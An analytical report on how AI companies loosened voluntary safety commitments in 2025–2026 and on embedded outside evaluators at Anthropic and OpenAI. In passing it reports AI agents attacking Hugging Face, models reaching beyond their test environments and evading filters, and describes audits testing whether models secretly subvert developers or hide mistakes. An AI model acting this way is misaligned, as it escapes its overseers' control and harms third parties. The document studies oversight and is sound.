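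GovAI's criticism of version 3.0 is harder to answer. If no company can act alone, Anthropic should be pushing hard for rules that bind all of them, and GovAI thought it was doing less than its own argument required, according to Sofi. In autumn 2026 Nathan Calvin, a lawyer and campaigner for AI regulation, included the new policy in a list of complaints about the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility, Zvi reports. Amodei also pointed out that Anthropic had supported California's safety law and had held back its Mythos models from general release between February and June 2026 while it built stronger protections against cyberattacks.

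The Mythos delay is decent evidence that a company can wait without a promise requiring it to. It is weaker evidence about what Anthropic would do if a rival were close behind, since Amodei believes the company had a lead of several months and gave up much of it.

Version 3.0 also added requirements that Anthropic publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and that outsiders review it in some circumstances. The version list in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows that the company amended the policy four more times by July. In April, according to Anthropic's policy page, it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. These changes make the company's actions easier to see, but they do not oblige it to stop.

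Anthropic stated in the 2025 version of the policy that it helped to satisfy the White House and Seoul commitments. The 2026 version mentions neither. Anthropic could still defend the 2026 version under the Seoul text, because the text lets approaches evolve and Anthropic published its reasons. But it is difficult to see how a company can keep a commitment not to deploy a model above its threshold while reserving the right to deploy one if a competitor does.

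### How well companies have kept their word

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tried to measure compliance with the eight 2023 commitments. It used a detailed rubric to score 16 companies on what each had publicly disclosed. The seven companies that signed first averaged about 69 per cent, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged about 45 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent.

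Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. The average was about 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. The researchers could only score what was public, and companies have good reasons not to describe their defences, so a low score may reflect secrecy rather than weak security. A high score may reflect how much a company publishes. OpenAI came first in the study and also made two of the four changes described here, which is possible because a company that loosens its rules publicly can still score well.

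The study is now mainly of historical interest, because it covers the first set of promises and earlier models. More recent judgements are less systematic:

- The International AI Safety Report of 2026, a review by many institutions, found that most risk management at leading AI companies was still voluntary, according to Sofi.
- The Midas Project, which tracks changes to company policies, found a "consistent pattern" in which commitments gave way when they conflicted with releasing a model. The group exists to find such failures, so its examples are better evidence that they happen than of how often.
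- METR questioned the methods in a risk report but agreed that the risk was low, according to Zvi's summary in autumn 2026.

Nobody can yet score companies on their most important promise, which is to hold back a model that is too dangerous. When a framework depends on words such as "acceptable" or "sufficiently", two honest assessors could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

### Who can object, and with what effect

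No signatory of the Seoul commitments is known to have formally protested another's change. The text provides no procedure for doing so, and no committee hears complaints. Companies also have little reason to object, because complaining would draw attention to their own frameworks, while keeping quiet lets them cite the change as a precedent if they later relax their own rules. OpenAI and Anthropic have instead made their rivals' conduct a reason to lower safeguards, or a condition for keeping them, in their own documents. Because the commitments are not a treaty, the companies' silence has no legal effect.

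The governments that announced the commitments have not publicly found any company in breach. The 60 parliamentarians who wrote to Google did not speak for the British government. A government can still pressure a company privately or offer it incentives. In September 2026 several companies made new pledges on outside evaluators and signed a White House accord, but these are voluntary too.

Courts may have more influence in the long run. Wildeford notes that judges often look at what similar companies do when deciding whether a company was negligent. If most AI developers test for a danger and one does not, a person harmed by that developer has a stronger case. The same reasoning could weaken the standard of care if the leading companies all drop a precaution.

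Legislators have begun to make companies follow their published safety frameworks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and prohibits misleading statements about their compliance. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Because of this law, the Midas Project could argue in the dispute over a table in OpenAI's framework that the company had acted illegally. No penalty is known to have followed.

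SB 53 has a large gap because companies still write their own frameworks and can amend them, as long as they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law would therefore not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its promise. A company also benefits from drafting its framework ambiguously, since the law excuses statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

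Companies can also separate their legal duties from their more ambitious promises. Anthropic uses a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet requirements such as SB 53. Calvin called it weaker than the company's main policy and said it contained no binding rules on the use of models inside the company. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves a similar purpose, while its Preparedness Framework covers practices that may go beyond the law. An innocent reason for having two documents is that the law and the company set different thresholds. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, while OpenAI's much higher threshold is thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars. But if the law applies only to the narrower document, a company can keep reinterpreting the more ambitious one with little legal risk.

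The European Union can impose much heavier penalties. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which binds them whether or not they sign. The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to providers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Signatories agree to keep checking whether their safeguards work and to send their frameworks and any updates to the EU's AI Office. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine these providers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, 3 per cent is $600 million, compared with $1 million for a violation in California.

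The European Commission can also ask a company why it changed its framework and judge the answer. No other signatory of the Seoul text has this power, and it is too early to say how strictly the Commission will use it. In 2027, New York's RAISE Act will add duties similar to California's.

### The five questions

1. What did the text say? The Seoul signatories promised to set their own risk thresholds and not to develop or deploy a model that they could not keep below them. They also agreed that their approaches could evolve if they explained why.
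2. Who changed its meaning, and in which direction? Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all loosened their own obligations. OpenAI and Anthropic each amended a framework openly, while Google and OpenAI also relied on readings that their critics rejected.
3. How did the others respond? Watchdogs, researchers and some British parliamentarians objected. No other signatory is known to have protested.
4. What could each side withhold? Rivals could withhold their own restraint, which would only have made matters worse. Critics could damage a company's reputation, and regulators in California and the EU can now seek fines.
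5. Where does it stand now? The Seoul commitments remain in place with their wording unchanged. OpenAI's clause about rivals is not known to have been used, its reading of the cyber safeguards is still disputed, and Anthropic's unconditional promise to pause has gone. The law in California makes companies keep to their published frameworks, but leaves them free to rewrite those frameworks.

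## The pledge to give outside evaluators employee-like access

Anthropic and OpenAI loosened their safety frameworks in public, but outsiders could see little of how the companies applied them internally. In September 2026 both promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access to its internal systems. Anthropic gave one group access close to that of its own staff in October. OpenAI signed narrower agreements with four groups in November, and critics said it was backing out of its promise. OpenAI responded by pointing to a weaker commitment it had made 17 days after the first promise, rather than by arguing for a new reading of that promise.

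### Two promises and a one-page accord

Dario Amodei made Anthropic's pledge on 12 September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed embedded evaluators, coordination among AI companies on the pace of development, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for its rivals. The blogger Zvi describes this as a pledge of "employee-level access" in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

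Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied the same day that OpenAI would match it. He promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Elon Musk, founder of the rival company xAI, posted "Dario is right" without committing xAI to anything.

A recent investigation at OpenAI showed how little outside researchers can do in a short visit. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company let three outside researchers investigate, two of them from METR. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the researchers initially had two days on site and six in total. They had so much material to review that they "had to heavily delegate" the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much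 worse than a human researcher's.

"Employee-like access" is somewhat ambiguous, because a receptionist and a safety researcher at OpenAI have very different access. The sensible comparison is with an employee whose work is similar to the evaluator's. Such an employee can usually search internal documents, read colleagues' messages and ask them questions without special permission.

The companies' next commitment was much less demanding. On 29 September the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Donald Trump. The text takes up one page. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of it, including four "layers of controls and audits" that each company agreed to set up:

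1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. These controls should also stop models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" that assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended".
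4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal and external auditors.

The accord has no legal force, though AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* reports that Trump called it "morally binding". National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that the accord imposes no penalties, assigns no federal agency to supervise the companies, and doesn't name the auditors or specify what they must test. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the text leaves open the possibility of turning the four steps into law.

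AP found that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. Alex Pascal, who directs a centre for the study of the internet and society, told AP that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. But the accord did respond to real events. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the clause about hacking followed disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had reached beyond their test environments.

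None of the four layers covers how much an outside evaluator should see, how long the work should last or whether the results should be public. A company could hire an auditor for a week, show it selected documents, send the auditor's report to the board and publish nothing. That would be a poor audit, but the company could still claim to have honoured the accord.

On the day of the signing, Trump also ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The United States had already used the term on 25 September for a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In its statement the next day, China called the same talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

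### METR's terms and Anthropic's answer

Before any evaluator got this access, the companies and the evaluators had to agree on who would control the results. Reuters reported in mid-October that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. In a later story carried by CNA, Reuters explained that this issue is hard to resolve because information a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also be evidence about a model's risks.

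Suppose a new training method halves the cost of a model but also causes the model to hide its mistakes. An evaluator would have to describe the method to explain the danger properly, but allowing this would help the company's rivals.

On 14 October METR proposed terms for such work. It wanted developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to disclose any redactions or limits on access. Privacy matters because an employee who thinks the company is cutting corners will say less if a manager knows about the conversation. Timely publication matters because a report that appears a year late may describe a model that nobody uses any more.

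METR also set out that month how it would assess a developer's unreleased models. According to Mother Jones, its researchers would ideally have access "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have", including the training code. That wording makes clear that the standard is a researcher's access rather than a receptionist's, although "ideally" suggests that METR saw this as a goal rather than a minimum. According to Zvi, METR also asked to analyse internal incidents and gave Hugging Face as its example.

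Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR the next day. It gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams have. Anthropic is also encouraging its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch report.

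METR will publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic said that it cannot veto the findings but can require redactions within narrowly defined categories. METR may publicly dispute a redaction as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed. These terms on publication and redactions are close to what METR had proposed.

Reuters describes customer data, legally privileged information and the details of a model's architecture as off limits to METR, while UA.News lists them as things Anthropic may remove from a report. Both accounts could be true, because evaluators who share an office with Anthropic's staff may come across things they have no formal right to see.

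A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open in them. METR's proposal, Anthropic's announcement and the report on Anthropic's earlier demands all came out in the same week, so publicity may have helped, though Anthropic could have agreed to the terms before then.

Anthropic chose METR, and experts told Reuters that this made them concerned about evaluators' independence. Anthropic compared its approach to banking, where regulators place permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. The comparison makes the arrangement sound more independent than it is, because bank inspectors work for the government and banks cannot choose or dismiss them.

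METR is also the only evaluator with this much freedom. Anthropic is developing three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Middle | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact |
| Highest | Close to an employee's | Similar to the middle tier |

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest tier and still needs Anthropic's permission to publish. It is reviewing the chapter of Anthropic's August risk report on chemical and biological weapons, which are among the most serious dangers the accord names. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review.

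METR promised to describe the limits of its work openly, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. On 5 November it published an assessment of how far Anthropic was using AI to speed up its own research. The assessment raised concerns about how close leading companies are to having AI build more powerful AI by itself, NPR reports. This is modest evidence that METR will publish worrying findings about Anthropic, whether or not it drew on its new access for this one. Finding that Anthropic had broken its own rules would test that willingness more severely.

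### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced that it had signed agreements with four organisations. Each would work within an agreed scope and receive "access to some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what its evaluation needed. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training) among these resources.

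**Apollo Research** will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, by testing four claims:

- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
- OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

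Apollo's researchers can query checkpoints and read records of models' reasoning during training. OpenAI limits them to the agreed claims, models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but it has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it looks bad.

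OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo can speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches the Apollo team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

Suppose an approved engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a weekend, but OpenAI declines to confirm this when Apollo asks. If the logs for that weekend fall within the agreed scope, Apollo can check them and publish what it finds. Otherwise, it can tell readers only that OpenAI refused to confirm something and how this limits Apollo's conclusions.

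Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will study OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. Transluce staff will work on site for six weeks from early December, and OpenAI must approve each of them. They will have access to a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot and will publicly report what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

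Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. The second category is very broad, since almost everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public at first. Transluce also cannot publish any results about internal-only models, which outsiders know least about. The OpenAI Foundation board's safety and security committee will receive the complete report. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to this committee, which ranks above the managers Transluce deals with.

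METR has a much narrower job at OpenAI than at Anthropic. It will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI conceded in a footnote that the scope was "less expansive" than METR's October proposal. The two have provisionally agreed to a broader test of OpenAI's monitoring but have not settled what it will cover.

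Goodfire will use interpretability methods to study what happens inside models during training. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use it to fix problems, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Zvi thinks this looks much like contract work. He also notes a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests some independence, but Goodfire is badly placed to audit models it is helping to improve.

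| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people | Number not announced; OpenAI approves each |
| Time | Anthropic's model is the permanent bank inspector | Four months | Six weeks, with a follow-up planned for early 2027 |
| Staff contacts | Anthropic encourages staff to share as they would with colleagues | Employees OpenAI selects | Researchers OpenAI makes available |
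| Publication | No company veto | Two reports; staff remarks need confirmation | Own editorial control, but nothing on internal-only models |
| Redactions | Narrowly defined categories | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Public dispute over redactions | Allowed, without revealing the content | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions | Transluce can state that they affected its conclusions |

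These agreements are still a large improvement on the Hugging Face investigation. Three researchers with six days each could have spent at most 18 working days on site between them, while six people working full time for four months spend about 500.

### Whether OpenAI narrowed its promise

The clearest evidence that OpenAI narrowed its promise comes from Transluce, one of its assessors, which writes that its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". Transluce used Altman's own phrase, and it had little to gain from writing this about a company it had just agreed to work with.

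Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging system. Slack access matters because evaluators often do not know what to ask. If an OpenAI engineer complained to a colleague that a model kept evading a filter, an employee who searched for the filter's name might find the message. Without Slack, Apollo could have access to every record in its agreed scope and never learn of the problem.

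Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also said that it was retreating from the pledge. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Another, Mikita Balesni, said he had watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access, and that nobody had a good answer when he asked colleagues why the auditors needed to negotiate at all.

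Korbak and Balesni were close to the work, and Transluce's published terms support them on the main point, though people who have just lost their jobs may judge their former employer harshly. According to Zvi, OpenAI said the dismissals were for inappropriately sharing information during an outside safety collaboration. He thinks they could make other employees afraid to speak to evaluators. That seems likely whether or not OpenAI was justified, since employees who remember the dismissals will probably be careful even with approved assessors.

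OpenAI responded that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that the access was deep. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, wrote that the access covered "some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use". OpenAI also called the agreements a first phase that it expected to deepen, and said that assessors may ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

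The lack of a standard is a good reason to start cautiously, but it does not explain why Altman promised more. His promise itself set a standard, and Anthropic had shown a month earlier that a company could come close to meeting it.

The claim about depth is stronger, because Apollo can question unfinished models and read records of their reasoning, which many of OpenAI's employees probably cannot do. Wide access also adds risk, since every outsider who can read a company's messages might leak them or lose a laptop. If an evaluator's job is to test a particular safety claim, deep access to the relevant models may be enough.

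Altman's phrase, however, suggested an evaluator with an employee's freedom, who could notice problems that the company had not chosen to examine. Zvi notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This is a serious omission, given the dispute over what OpenAI's framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex.

Mother Jones goes further, arguing that no investigation is truly independent if OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors examine. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so the magazine is not neutral. Its objection is fair, but it also partly applies to Anthropic, which picked its own evaluators and decides what they may not see.

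OpenAI's best defence is that the first phase has only just begun. Transluce expects "broader and deeper embedded access" in early 2027, for an assessment that OpenAI estimates will take about eight weeks. Nathan Calvin called the METR agreement "extremely narrow" but thought the collaborations were a reasonable first step. It will be hard to disagree with Korbak if the 2027 agreements repeat the present limits, but the pilots will look like a cautious start if the new agreements let assessors speak freely to staff and read internal messages.

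### How the weaker accord became the yardstick

In its November announcement, OpenAI wrote that the assessments "also support our commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Zvi noticed that it did not mention Altman's pledge. The sentence gave readers a standard that OpenAI could meet much more easily than Altman's pledge. ITPro took it as an admission that political pressure had forced OpenAI to act, which reads too much into it.

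Suppose a landlord tells tenants that a surveyor may look at any room in the building. The city's landlords then sign a code requiring "an independent inspection" of every building. The landlord later lets a surveyor into only the boiler room and announces that the building complies with the code. The announcement is true, and the landlord has not had to explain why the surveyor wasn't allowed into the other rooms.

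OpenAI gains from this comparison without having to defend a loose reading of "employee-like", whereas Reagan's lawyers had to defend their reading of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. OpenAI can describe its pilots accurately, cite the accord and leave others to bring up what Altman wrote on social media. Because a president and five other companies also signed the accord, journalists and officials are more likely to measure OpenAI against it than against Altman's post.

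The accord does not release OpenAI from the earlier promise. Under Article 59 of the Vienna Convention, a later treaty ends an earlier one only if the parties intended the later one to govern the matter or the two cannot be applied together. The same reasoning suits voluntary promises fairly well. OpenAI could both give evaluators employee-like access and satisfy the accord, as Anthropic largely has with METR.

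OpenAI's pilots go beyond the accord in one important way, because the assessors will publish reports and the accord requires only reports to the board. The pilots may fall short even of the accord in scope, because the four assessments concentrate on alignment, while the accord also covers controls on cybersecurity and on biological and chemical threats. Zvi considers it plausible that OpenAI is meeting the accord. OpenAI will probably need to add assessors in those areas or count work that other outside testers already do for it.

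It would have been more straightforward for OpenAI to say that employee-like access had turned out to be too risky or too hard to arrange, and to explain what it would offer instead, much as Anthropic did when it gave up its promise to pause. Because OpenAI has not withdrawn Altman's promise, outsiders can still hold the company to it.

### The deadlines of December and January

On 3 December, officials from Trump's AI task force met representatives of the companies and set the accord's first dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists what the White House said the companies had agreed to.

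By 31 December 2026 they will:

- form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety
- announce how they will put their internal controls in place

By 31 January 2027 they will:

- have minimum internal standards for those controls
- "aim to" have an independent committee of the board meet to review compliance

The dates let outsiders tell whether a company is late, but nobody announced a penalty for missing one. The standards are also internal, so one company's minimum may be much lower than another's. The promise about board meetings is even weaker, because a company can keep it by trying to hold a meeting and failing.

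Anthropic and OpenAI already had outside evaluators before the December meeting. Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, also took part and accepted the same dates. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had welcomed the accord as "a significant positive step" that should make people more confident in the companies' technology. How much the accord achieves will depend on which auditors these companies choose and what they let the auditors see. Any of the four could meet the December deadline with an auditor who sees far less than METR does at Anthropic, or even less than Transluce does at OpenAI.

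The deadlines could also weaken the September promises. If four companies appoint auditors with narrow access and the White House declares that all six have complied, OpenAI's pilots will look generous by comparison. Anthropic would then be giving METR more than its rivals give anyone, and its lawyers or investors might press it to give less. Other companies could instead copy the arrangement if METR's reports win Anthropic enough trust from customers and regulators.

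OpenAI also has to answer to California, which did not sign the accord. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company around the time it announced the assessments. According to ITPro, he described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI can contest these allegations. But the state can ask the court to order OpenAI to hand over internal documents, so California's lawyers may eventually read messages that no embedded assessor has been allowed to see.

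### The five questions

1. What did the text say? Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", to match a pledge by Anthropic. In the White House Accord, six companies promised to work with an external auditor or evaluator but set no minimum level of access.
2. Who changed its meaning, and in which direction? OpenAI loosened its own promise in practice by granting much narrower access. It cited the accord in support and did not offer a new reading of Altman's words.
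3. How did the others respond? Former employees and outside researchers protested, and Transluce stated publicly that its access was not employee-like. Anthropic had by then given METR much broader access.
4. What could each side withhold? OpenAI controls access to its systems and staff. The assessors could refuse to take part, which would deny OpenAI their credibility but also leave the public with less information. None of the four did so.
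5. Where does it stand now? Altman's promise is neither withdrawn nor fulfilled. OpenAI's pilots are due to lead to broader assessments in 2027, and the accord's first deadlines fall on 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027.
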